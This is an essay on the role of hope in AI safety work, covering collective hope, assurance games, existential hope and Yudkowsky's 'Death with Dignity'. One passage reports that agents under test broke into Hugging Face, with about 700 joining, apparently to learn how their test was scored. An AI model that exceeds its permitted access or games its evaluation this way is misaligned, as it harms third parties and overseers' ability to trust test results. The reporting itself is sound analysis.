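Hoping in AI companies may help them avoid accountability. The father in Martin's example stops being angry because he decides that his daughter isn't yet fully able to do what he asked. If the public takes the same attitude to a company with billions of dollars and thousands of skilled employees, it excuses an organization that has the means to do what was asked. The company can break a commitment, face disappointment rather than penalties, and publish a new document for people to hope in. People who hope in the company may also put off asking for a law.

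Someone who hopes in a company can reply that she is holding it to a standard, since it could not fall short without one. Walker's account supports this reply. Wilburn quotes Walker as writing that normative expectations "can be trusting when they embody a hopeful attitude", so a person can both demand that a company keep its word and hope that it will. Walker also thinks that carelessly destroying people's hope is a serious wrong, so a company that invites the public to hope in it takes on more responsibility.

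The reply is weaker if hope means what Martin describes, because she defines normative hope as hoping that someone will do something without insisting on it. That attitude suits good acts that a company doesn't owe anyone, such as sharing a costly safety method with its rivals. It doesn't suit duties such as reporting test results honestly and safeguarding against mass death. The researcher can hope that Anthropic goes beyond its duties and still insist that it fulfill them.

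Insisting takes support from others as well as the right attitude. Walker regards repairing a wrong as a task for the whole community, which has to uphold the norms its members depend on. She notes that victims of mass violence are sometimes hurt more by those who fail to stand with them than by the original attack. The stakes of a dropped corporate pledge are different, but here too a complaint from one researcher has little effect if everybody else ignores it. Courts, regulators and outside reviewers can impose consequences on a company that one disappointed person can't.

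They also need a fixed standard to apply. Anthropic's published changelog lists four further versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes this fast, and the company has long described its approach as iterative. But a reviewer who compares the company's conduct in May with the text in force in July could miss a commitment that it broke and then removed, so she should check each decision against the version in force on the day the company made it.

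## Shared hope in communities working on AI safety

A company can ignore one disappointed researcher more easily than a thousand. The others may also affect how long each researcher keeps trying. People who work on AI safety often write about what "we" can still hope for, which suggests that they hope as a community as well as individually.

### When a hope becomes collective

In *Hope, Solidarity, and Justice*, Stockdale distinguishes hopes that many people happen to have from collective hopes, which people have together. Stockdale's example of the first kind is the hope to be happy, which almost everyone has. The hope for gender justice in the Me Too movement is collective. A farmer in Peru and an AI researcher who have never heard of each other may both hope that humanity survives AI, but they don't have that hope together.

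People who hope together want the same outcome, know that the others want it too, and depend on one another's efforts to reach it. In *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), the philosopher Victoria McGeer similarly writes that shared hopes become collective when people see themselves as hoping, and so acting, together for ends they endorse as a community.

Stockdale builds on the perceptual theory of hope that she developed with Milona, so she asks for something more emotional. She thinks a hope is collective when it meets three conditions:

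- At least some other people share it.
- Acting together causes it or makes it stronger.
- People's expressions of hope affect one another until an atmosphere of hope spreads through the group.

Stockdale imagines a woman who joins a march out of anger, with very little hope for women's rights. As the woman listens to the speeches and sees other people nod and cheer, she starts to feel hopeful, and her own cheering encourages them. Stockdale also quotes Rita Wong, a Canadian writer who joined a protest walk through Alberta's tar sands. Wong thought that on her own she would have "shrunk down into despair", but among the other walkers she felt a quiet hope alongside her sickness at the destruction.

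Stockdale concludes that collective hope belongs to the group and isn't just the sum of its members' hopes, mainly because it feels different from hoping alone. That doesn't follow. Singing in a choir also feels different from singing alone, but each singer's feelings are still her own. Stockdale's third condition, a shared atmosphere, also fits a march better than a research field whose members mostly know one another through papers and forum posts. By McGeer's definition, a dozen engineers on three continents can hope collectively without such an atmosphere.

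### How people support one another's hopes

McGeer's idea of mutual support comes from child development. Parents treat a baby's movements as if they were deliberate, which helps the baby learn to act deliberately. Psychologists call this scaffolding. McGeer thinks adults do something similar for one another when they take each other's hopes seriously, and she calls this peer scaffolding.

Her main example is from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The town suspects the doctor, Lydgate, of accepting money to keep quiet about a patient's death. He is ready to give up on his hospital when Dorothea, who might fund it, tells him she knows he did nothing dishonorable and asks for his side of the story. She doesn't solve his problem, but he begins to recover his confidence. He had helped her in much the same way earlier, during her unhappy marriage, when his plans for the hospital gave her something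 she thought worth supporting.

McGeer contrasts this "responsive" hope with two ways of hoping badly. Wishful hopers wait for someone else to bring about what they want, while willful hopers rely too much on themselves and treat other people as tools. The banker Bulstrode, a willful hoper also in *Middlemarch*, conceals an heiress's whereabouts because he is sure her money will serve God better in his hands. A modern Bulstrode might run an AI laboratory and hide bad test results from regulators, convinced that humanity's survival depends on his company winning.

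McGeer says that supporting a person's hope sometimes means challenging her goals or methods, as long as the challenge encourages her to act for herself. So a colleague who shows the researcher why her deception test can't work, and then helps her look for another, supports her hope better than one who tells her the test is brilliant.

McGeer argues that such communities make people less likely to slide from disappointment into despair, though they may not make any particular hope more likely to come true. But when a project needs many people, keeping them from despair can make the project more likely to succeed.

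### A team of ten

Suppose the researcher and nine colleagues are building tools to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty. The project fails unless at least eight of the ten stay to the end. Each of her colleagues has a 70% chance of staying, independently of the others. If she talks with them about what could still go right and takes their ideas seriously, each colleague's chance rises to 80%. These figures are invented.

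| What the researcher does | Colleagues who must stay | Chance that each stays | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 of 9 | 70% | 19.6% |
| Stays but keeps her hope to herself | 7 of 9 | 70% | 46.3% |
| Stays and encourages the others | 7 of 9 | 80% | 73.8% |

If m colleagues must stay and each does so with probability p, the chance of success is

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to 9,

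where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. By staying, she adds about 27 percentage points, and by encouraging the others she adds about 27 more. If the finished tools would raise the chance of a good AI outcome by a tenth of a percentage point, her encouragement raises it from 5% to about 5.03%.

The example depends on the team being close to its threshold. If any four people could finish the job, the project would have more than a 99% chance of success even if she said nothing. Encouragement can also do harm, by keeping nine people on a poor project when they could be working on a better one. A pay rise might also keep people in their jobs, though a small nonprofit may find it easier to offer hope.

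AI companies face a threshold too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among people building AI that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. Whether hope would help depends on whether this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing is worth 2 to a company whatever its rival does, that slowing down is worth 4 if the rival also slows, and that slowing alone is worth 0. If q is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4q on average, so the company does better to slow when q is above 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

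In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain even more by racing while its rival slowed, say 5 instead of 2. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, however confident the company was in its rival. The companies would need a treaty or a law that penalized racing.

Even in the assurance game, a company that thinks its rival has a 5% chance of slowing down should keep racing. Hope makes a difference there only if it leads someone to do something, such as opening talks, that gives the other side good reason to raise its estimate of that chance.

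### What hope does in politics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Titus Stahl distinguishes three roles for hope in politics. Hope is instrumental when it motivates people to pursue their goals. It is constitutive when politics can't begin without it. It is justificatory when people defend a policy by appealing to hopes they reasonably hold.

*Hope in political philosophy*, by Blöser, Huber and Moellendorf, discusses Hobbes and Spinoza, and hope's constitutive role in politics is easiest to see in Hobbes. He thought everyone rationally ought to seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it. If two governments have no hope that the other will ever limit its AI projects, neither has much reason to send a negotiator, and without negotiators there can be no politics between them on the issue.

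A minister could use hope to justify spending on treaty inspections. She could argue that it is reasonable to hope for a treaty, even if one is unlikely, and that a treaty would require inspections. But the public has to be able to share that hope. Stahl (2018) points out in *Why Politics Needs Hope (But No Longer Inspires It)* that we can hope our opponents will change their minds, but we can't share that hope with them. For example, a campaigner can't ask Marc Andreessen to share her hope that he will come to favor a slowdown. She might do better to start from something they both hope for, such as new cures, and argue that a catastrophe would destroy the chance of finding them.

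Hope also depends partly on institutions. According to the encyclopedia, Darrel Moellendorf argued in 2006 that citizens of societies moving from severe injustice toward justice need hope to take the risks that change requires. Their institutions must therefore supply what he calls the "institutional bases of hope", such as open debate and freedom to campaign.

AI safety researchers aren't in that position, but they could use similar supports. A researcher has better grounds for hoping her test will matter if a regulator has to read the results, if the law protects her when she reports a danger, and if her salary doesn't come from the company she is criticizing. These supports are more dependable than encouragement from a colleague, who may become discouraged herself.

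### Existential hope

Some people in the field have tried to define what to hope for as well as what to prevent. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" as a counterpart to existential risk. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and existential hope is the chance of an existential "eucatastrophe". They borrowed that word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for a sudden happy turn in a story.

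They define both events by the expected value of the future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. A catastrophe destroys a large fraction of this expected value, and a eucatastrophe makes it much greater than it was before. Suppose the researcher values a good AI outcome at 100 and everything else at 0. At her credence of 5%, the expected value is 5. If the great powers signed a treaty that raised her credence to 50%, the expected value would rise to 50. That would be a eucatastrophe even though very powerful AI hadn't arrived and might still go wrong. If talks broke down instead and her credence fell from 5% to 1%, the future would lose four fifths of its expected value. By this definition that would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died.

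Existential hope under this definition is a probability, so it could be high even if everyone despaired. The projects that promote it focus more on hope as an attitude. The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, runs a program called Existential Hope that collects and publishes visions of good futures. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, held a contest for descriptions of a good world in 2045 where human-level AI already existed. SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, published a monograph on existential hope in 2025.

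Projects that describe good futures in detail can help a community hope collectively, because "don't go extinct" gives people little to plan toward. They can also divide the community, since two people who agree completely about preventing extinction may find that one longs for a world without aging and the other would hate it. Describing a future in detail also doesn't make it more probable.

### "Have we already lost?"

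In April 2026 a series of posts on LessWrong asked whether the AI safety community had already lost. *Have we already lost?* (2026) defined losing as passing the point after which doom is both likely and "effectively outside of our control". The author, who had helped write an early proposal for voluntary company safety policies, answered no but was more pessimistic than two years earlier.

The author described a plan from 2024. Companies would commit themselves to slow down when their systems became dangerous. This would buy time, which people would use to get AI systems to help solve the remaining technical and political problems. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the author gave five reasons for thinking the plan was going badly:

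- Companies' voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to hold.
- AI was progressing so fast that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.
- The most ambitious technical research hadn't paid off in a big way.
- The community had put most of its talent into one company, Anthropic.
- The US administration was openly opposed to "AI safety" and was making international cooperation harder.

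The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives the reasons for optimism. Hardly anyone working on AI wants to die, the American public distrusts the industry, and most government safety institutes and company safety teams have survived. Real incidents have made people take the danger more seriously, and European governments seem readier to defy the United States. Improvised methods of controlling AI have also worked on more capable systems than some people expected.

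Anthropic appears on both lists. Its models had become as good as OpenAI's, which helps if the company uses a lead to slow down. But the author also thought the community no longer existed independently of Anthropic. Commenters called this an exaggeration, and one said it was false of governance and policy work, though plausible for technical research. If it is even partly true, many people's hopes depend on the same institution, and a scandal at Anthropic could discourage them all at once.

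Another commenter objected to the definition of losing, because other people might still be able to steer the outcome even if the community couldn't. This seems right, and it fits the author's list, where several of the reasons for optimism concern voters and governments. A reader at LessWrong can hope that voters insist on safety laws, though by McGeer's definition this isn't a collective hope until they start working together. A third commenter said that the 2024 plan belonged to the groups around Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, and that others had been trying to make sure there were other plans.

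One of the reasons for optimism soon looked weaker. The author had written that AI systems were bad at covert action and showed no sign of coherently pursuing their own goals. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, which is far from trying to take over the world, but it is still worrying that so many worked together.

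The attack affected morale in at least one case. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments for doom convincing in 2022, but not feeling that they were real or doing much about them. Fear can evidently affect people in a way that argument doesn't. Posts like these show how particular people felt, but their writers may be unusually gloomy or resilient, so the posts are a poor substitute for a survey of the field.

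### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter initially had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

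The letter asks for less than some headlines suggested. Its signers say that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

Because this hope is vague, people can share it without agreeing on the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% and someone who puts it at 95% can both want the option to slow down. But they may disagree as soon as a government proposes an actual limit.

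The letter also creates the mutual awareness that collective hope requires. An engineer at Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist can now each see that the other wants a way to slow down. In an assurance game, this gives each a reason to think the other side is more likely to cooperate, but a weak one, because signing requires little sacrifice and doesn't bind anyone's employer.

The signers may not be hopeful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, sees the letter as proof that many of them are "terrified". Stockdale's account allows for this. She argues that solidarity often begins when people lose hope in the usual remedies, as many in Me Too had lost hope in the courts, and that acting together can give them a new hope. The signers may have lost hope that their companies will slow down alone.

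Stockdale also discusses Rebecca Solnit, who thinks activists should hope only for small victories, since the world will never be perfect. The letter aims at a fairly small victory, but small victories over AI may be worth less than the ones Solnit has in mind. If protesters stop a pipeline, the land it would have crossed is safe for now even if they lose every later campaign, whereas a tool for slowing AI protects no one unless it is used in time.

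### Pressure to sound hopeful or doomed

When people depend on one another's hope, they have a reason to be careful about what they say. In the team of ten, a member who privately thinks the project has no chance could leave it without the eighth person by saying so. That member may therefore keep quiet, and the others will overestimate how hopeful the team is. They may stay on a project that most of them would have left if everyone had spoken honestly.

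Documented pressure to sound hopeful is mostly mild, and the clearest example comes from outside the safety community. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyze Andreessen's manifesto and find that he treats optimism as a moral duty and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Their analysis does not show whether anyone has felt obliged to comply.

Gabriel Alfour describes pressure to tone down talk of doom in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He reports that people advised his campaign group, ControlAI, to concentrate on "current issues" because talking about extinction might backfire. The group ignored the advice, and he says that 112 British lawmakers now support its campaign. This is his own account, and the advisers may have been giving honest tactical advice.

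Social pressure can also push people toward gloom. After the LessWrong contributor posted reasons for hope, a reader soon asked for the discouraging truths as well. One skeptical reader isn't much pressure, but if hopeful posts always attract suspicion and bleak ones don't, people who want to seem serious will learn to sound bleak. Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which advised readers to stop expecting to survive, may have encouraged this, but that is a guess.

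The charge that people use hope to recruit or raise money is also mostly speculation. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* complains that a co-founder of Meta largely funds the Effective Altruism Forum, where the discussion took place, and that many influential people there have money in AI companies. If that is true, they have a motive to make the companies' safety work sound promising, but that isn't evidence that any of them has done so. Better evidence would be a laboratory telling recruits that its safety plan was likely to work while its own staff privately put the chance at one in ten.

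The worry is reasonable even without such a case. Blöser and colleagues describe critics of political hope who think powerful people can use it to keep the oppressed in their place. A company could similarly keep well-paid researchers from resigning, though they are not oppressed, by persuading them that the world's best hope is for them to stay.

A group can also exclude people who don't share its hope. Sally Scholz, a philosopher Stockdale discusses, holds that hope is the only feeling political solidarity requires. If she were right, the researcher's despairing colleague couldn't fully belong to a movement for AI safety. Stockdale disagrees, because people join protests out of anger or duty even when they think they will lose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Hope Under Oppression* reports Stockdale's later suggestion that solidarity can grow from faith in the value of the work itself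 and then strengthen hope.

Stockdale seems right on this point, and it matters for the team of ten because the project needs eight people who will finish the work. A gloomy engineer who always turns up counts as one of the eight. The team can keep her and guard against false cheer by asking everyone to write down a private estimate before discussing whether to go on.

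## The case for acting without hope: expected value and "dignity"

The gloomy engineer who always turns up does her share of the work without expecting it to succeed, and perhaps without hoping it will. The researcher might then wonder what purpose her own hope serves. She already knows how much she wants a good AI outcome and how likely she thinks it is. If she needs only these to decide what to do, she could stop hoping and still have all the same reasons to work.

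### From 5% to 5.1%

Suppose a project would raise the chance of a good AI outcome from 5% to 5.1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only the 8 billion people alive today, and assume that they all live if the outcome is good and all die if it isn't. The expected gain is

(0.051 − 0.05) × 8 billion = 8 million lives.

If the project costs $20 million, it saves a life for every $2.50 on average. These figures are invented, and a tenth of a percentage point is a huge effect for one project. But even with a thousandth of that effect, the project would still save a life for every $2,500.

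Hope doesn't appear in this calculation. According to the redundancy argument, it doesn't need to:

1. The researcher has enough reason to do the project if it would do more good on average than anything else she could do with the same time and money.
2. How much good it would do on average depends on how good the possible results are and how probable the project makes them.
3. On the standard account, her hope is a desire for the good outcome and a belief that it is possible. The calculation already includes the outcome's value and its exact probability, so her hope has nothing to add.
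4. If hope contains something more, it either leaves her decision as it was or leads her to do something less good.
5. So hope gives her no further reason to do the project.

Step 4 reflects an old worry, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that hope looks like a distortion if it motivates people without adding anything to their practical reasoning. A person who hopes in Martin's sense treats the odds as permitting her plans, but the calculation already shows whether they do. Rioux also mentions Jackson, who argues that substantial hope typically involves a very strong desire and gets its motivating power from that desire. If so, someone with the same desire and no hope should be just as motivated.

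The project's expected benefit doesn't depend on the 5% starting chance that makes the researcher's despairing colleague think there is little point in trying. The project would save the same 8 million lives on average if it moved the chance from 90% to 90.1%. Assuming that it can't do harm, it makes no difference 999 times in 1,000 for optimists and pessimists alike, because humanity would have survived or died anyway. The colleague can accept this without becoming more hopeful.

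### Dignity, measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended a version of acting without hope in "Death with Dignity", which he posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated by doubling a chance of survival that would still round to 0%, and suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers could take the post as a joke because of its date, but Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports having heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

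Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are

L = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A project that doubles the odds raises L by 1, or one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Bits added | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 499 | 1.00 | 0.1 points |
| 5% to 5.1% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 18.6 | 0.03 | 0.1 points |
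| One third to one half | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 16.7 points |

Raising the chance of survival from one third to one half adds about 167 times as much probability as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, but earns the same dignity. With 8 billion lives at stake, the first increase saves 1.3 billion on average and the second saves 8 million. The researcher's own project saves as many lives on average as the second increase, but earns about a thirtieth of the dignity. The same increase in probability earns more bits of dignity when the chances are low, but it doesn't save more lives. People who sometimes comfort a discouraged colleague by telling her that she makes more of a difference when the chances are low are therefore right only about dignity.

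Bits would therefore be a terrible way to divide money between two threatened cities, one with a 0.1% chance of survival and the other with one chance in three. They work better when the researcher compares projects from the same starting point, since L rises whenever p does, but she still has to be careful with gambles. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%. One project is certain to raise it to 0.2%, while a bolder one has a 1% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The bolder project is much better because it brings the overall chance to about 0.6%. But if she averages the bits each project might add, the bolder one scores only 0.1 and the safe one scores 1. She should calculate the overall chance first and then convert it to bits, which gives the bolder project a gain of about 2.6 bits.

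The best case for counting in bits is that many people are working on the problem. If ten teams each double odds that start at 1 to 999, humanity's chance of survival ends at about 51%. The team that happens to go first adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds nearly 17, but the last team could add so much only because the other nine had already raised the odds. Giving each team one bit for its doubling seems fair. It also gives the first team a reason to start, provided the others follow, since its work alone raises the chance only to 0.2%.

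Yudkowsky considers this possibility and agrees that, in principle, enough bits would save everyone. He doesn't expect it, and in a passage Ladish quotes he advises, "Don't focus your emotions on a goal you're probably not going to obtain." He thinks people should care about dignity because they can obtain it. He isn't telling them to accept death or stop working, since either would lower the log odds of survival. But he admits that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he has since eased off a little. Counting only bits would have given him no reason to ease off. Counting probability would, because doubling the odds raises the probability of survival far more near 50% than near zero.

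On the standard account of hope, Yudkowsky still hopes, as long as his 0% is a rounded figure. He wants humanity to survive, and he wants people to be ready in case he is wrong about something fundamental and an unexpected opportunity appears. He also warns them against assuming whatever would make their own plan work. He gives up emotional investment in survival and replaces it with a goal that people are almost sure to reach.

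Yudkowsky does this because he thinks the low odds leave people unmotivated. The redundancy argument doesn't address that problem, because it is about whether the researcher has reason to do the project, not whether she can motivate herself to act on that reason for three years.

### People who carry on anyway

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the LessWrong writer Ruby compares expecting an AI catastrophe to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone he loves has it, including his baby daughter. He refuses to take hope from the thought that "there's a chance", because he doesn't want to shift his beliefs toward something more pleasant. He still puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3% or 5%, and keeps working because a small chance of an astronomically good future is worth a great deal.

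Ruby also notices a temptation to become certain of doom, because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts less when a person has no hope left to lose. He tries to resist this too. He writes that if a fire burned $999,000 of your million dollars, you wouldn't burn the last $1,000. So he still enjoys meals, music and time with his daughter while he grieves.

Ruby describes his work as "creating space for miracles", by which he means putting himself in a position to use any luck that comes. Many people would call that hope, and on the standard account it is. He no longer uses hope to comfort himself, but he still wants a good outcome and gives it a few percent chance.

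Another LessWrong contributor, writing about how to fight without hope, describes a clearer case. Carol thinks her plan has less than a 10% chance of working. She feels hopeless, and frustrated with herself and her colleagues, but she works hard, perhaps from habit, to impress her friends, or because she has something to protect. Bob gives his plan the same odds and works just as hard, but he is proud of his colleagues for trying. Carol is imaginary, but if people like her exist, hope isn't necessary for effort. The writer ends by asking readers how people find motivation without hope. It would also be useful to know how many people like Carol are still working after five years.

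Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should do whatever most improves its log odds of survival. He objects to the phrase "dying with dignity", which reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers advice from the card game Magic: The Gathering, that a player who is losing badly should "play to her outs". This means working out which cards could still save her and playing so that she can win if she draws one.

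Suppose a card player has forty cards left to draw from, only two of them could save her (her "outs"), and she will lose on the next turn without one. Her chance of drawing one is 5%. She should make the move that wins if she does, even if it leaves her worse off if she doesn't. Ladish adds that someone who can't see any outs should spend her time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or talented people to work on them. He doesn't want anyone to settle on one clever scheme and pretend it will work.

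He says that he enjoys thinking about a glorious future and that it helps him get up in the morning. "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive," he writes. He considers his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, so they agree about what people should do but differ over which attitude will get them to do it. The most effective attitude probably varies from person to person, and each offers only his own experience as evidence.

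The card game is misleading in one respect, because a Magic player who loses narrowly has lost just as much as one who loses badly. The researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that people survive but lose control of their future, and how they would live in that case matters. She shouldn't make their lives much worse for a tiny increase in the chance of winning.

### When the numbers favor other work

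Someone who follows expected value has to accept its verdict when it goes against her. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In his simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect about 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The gain is

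(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The r cancels, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the future people save lasts five centuries on average. At 2%, they avert a tenth as much danger, but the future they save lasts ten times as long.

The pessimist does worse if both she and an optimist can lower the risk by the same number of percentage points. The researcher's project adds 0.1 points to humanity's chance of getting through this century. How much that is worth depends on the danger afterward:

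| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity gets through this one | Expected gain from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.005 centuries |
| 2% | 50 | 0.05 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 century |

She can reply that the danger is temporary. If very powerful AI arrives safely, it might protect humanity from most later threats, which would put her in the bottom row. This is the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title, a dangerous period followed by a long safe one. The reply is consistent, but it requires her to be pessimistic about the next few decades and optimistic about the next thousand centuries, and Thorstad doubts that we live in a time of perils. She may be assuming some of this safety without argument when she defines a good AI outcome as one in which humanity keeps a future worth having.

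*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) concludes that pessimism threatens the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticizes estimates that ignore background risk. Humanity may survive AI and still be destroyed by an engineered pandemic, so a researcher shouldn't credit her project with all the centuries that would follow if nothing else went wrong.

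In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of human extinction also always makes people less willing to wait for results. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect, because people can partly make up for it by having children. If extinction has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is only a 35% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit from work that takes ten years to produce results, as many kinds of safety research do.

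None of this undermines the figure of 8 million lives, which counted only people alive now. But anyone who justified the project by the vast future it might save needs to show that such a future would last. If she can't, and malaria research would do more good, then by the redundancy argument she should work on malaria, however much she hopes for a good AI outcome.

### Pettit's resolve

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, thinks hope helps people in a way that relying on probability estimates can't. He starts with the advice that a homeowner whose builder agrees to do the work for $100,000 should plan as though it will cost $110,000. She may still believe the lower figure, but she sets that belief aside when she chooses tiles and furniture. She also keeps to the higher figure when a material becomes cheaper, because she doesn't want her plans to change with every piece of news.

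Pettit sees hope as the positive counterpart of this precaution. When a person's low credence in success would make her lose heart, she acts as if success were going to happen, or at least had a good chance, and keeps doing so as the evidence changes. He calls this "cognitive resolve". He denies that it involves self-deception, because she can openly admit the real odds, just as the homeowner can admit that she trusts her builder.

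Pettit also explains why telling the researcher to maximize expected value wouldn't be enough. Few people know their own probabilities and values well enough to follow the advice, and those who did would be vulnerable to every change in them. Under that advice, she should choose alignment work over the tool for hospitals and banks only while her credence is above 3%. If her credence fell to 2% after a bad month and rose to 6% after a good one, she might keep changing projects and finish neither.

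A defender of redundancy can answer that the calculation should include what is lost by switching projects. The researcher can choose a project, agree to review it in a year, and ignore the monthly news unless something dramatic happens. That would give her all the steadiness she needs without hope. Pettit compares hope to planning, which keeps people from reopening a decision whenever their desires shift, and an ordinary plan seems able to protect her from shifting beliefs as well.

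Acting as if success were likely could also lead her to choose alignment when the hospital tool is far better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin and another philosopher, Cheshire Calhoun, object that hopeful people typically don't see themselves as acting this way. Hopeful people accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try.

Pettit's argument about discouragement is stronger. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which lowers their chance further. With hope, he writes, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". The move from 5% to 5.1% also depends on effort, because it assumed that the researcher would finish the project. Suppose she has a 70% chance of finishing it if she hopes and a 40% chance if she doesn't. In expectation, the project then adds 0.07 percentage points with hope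 and 0.04 without it, or 5.6 million lives instead of 3.2 million.

On these figures her hope is worth 2.4 million lives, so it isn't redundant. But it counts in the calculation as a cause of her finishing, as a good night's sleep might. She has a reason to sleep well because it will help her finish, but nobody would call that a reason to think the project worthwhile. Similarly, if hope helps her work, she has a reason to hope. The gloomy engineer, who would finish anyway, doesn't have this reason.

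Groups may need resolve more than individuals do. Pettit thinks people often can't be sure that others will do their part, so they agree to act as if everyone will, and the group falls apart when members go back to acting on their private doubts. In such cases acting on an assumption can help make it true, as when eight of the ten people on the researcher's team stay because they are acting as if eight will.

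### The value of picturing success

Luc Bovens thinks hope includes mental imagery as well as desire and belief. In a 2021 chapter, he describes a Lana Del Rey fan who would love her to perform nearby and knows that she might. The fan isn't hoping for it until he spends time imagining it, wondering which songs she would sing and who would go with him. *Are Hopeful Imaginings Valuable?* challenges the claim that hope always requires such imagery, but imagining success could be valuable even if people can hope without it.

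Bovens (1999), in *The value of hope*, argues that hope is valuable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his reasons: hope involves pleasant imagining, it helps people understand themselves, and it is part of loving someone, because loving a person includes thinking about how her life might go well. A father who expects an AI catastrophe may still picture his daughter at thirty, arguing with him about politics. Picturing that day doesn't make it more likely, but he would love her less well if he never thought about it.

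Someone who can do nothing about AI, such as a patient confined to bed, can have all these benefits of hope. Bovens has therefore shown that a life without hope would lack something good, but not that the researcher has more reason to do her project. The exception is if she can hope only while she is working on it, in which case the pleasure of hoping is a side benefit of the job.

The pleasure can also make disappointment worse. People mind losing what they had more than never having had it, and Bovens thinks something similar happens with what they have vividly imagined. When it doesn't come, they feel they have lost it. If AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to be disappointed, but the researcher would feel this loss earlier, as the odds got worse. This is the pain that Ruby says certainty would spare him.

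Bovens also claims, more practically, that hope helps people accept good gambles. He retells a story in which the economist Paul Samuelson offered his colleagues a bet on a coin toss, where they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused a single toss but was willing to play a hundred times. One toss is worth $50 on average, and over a hundred tosses the chance of losing money is less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks people who can afford the loss refuse the single toss because they focus on the loss, and that hope draws their attention back to the gain.

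Samuelson's colleague refused a favorable bet on one coin toss but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The researcher doesn't have that option, because humanity won't face the arrival of very powerful AI a hundred times. Hope may give her the courage to take the single bet, but on this view it only helps her do what the expected value calculation already recommended.

Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that hope can change which choice is rational. In one of her examples, Gabriel and Jules have each written a novel that six publishers have rejected. They want success equally and agree it is unlikely, but Gabriel keeps revising and submitting while Jules looks for other work. Rioux thinks both may be rational. Gabriel has the kind of hope that keeps his attention on how good success would be, so he gives more weight to the chance of a very good result than to the near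 certainty of a fairly good one.

To defend this, she uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows people with the same probabilities and values to weigh a chance differently. For a choice with one good and one bad possible result,

value = bad result + w(p) × (good result − bad result),

where p is the chance of the good result and w is the weight the person gives it. Ordinary expected value sets w(p) equal to p. A cautious person might use p², and a bold one √p. If a good AI outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, raising the chance from 5% to 5.1% is worth 0.001 on ordinary expected value. It is worth about 0.0022 to the bold person and 0.0001 to the cautious one. If the work costs the equivalent of 0.0015, the bold person should do it and the other two shouldn't.

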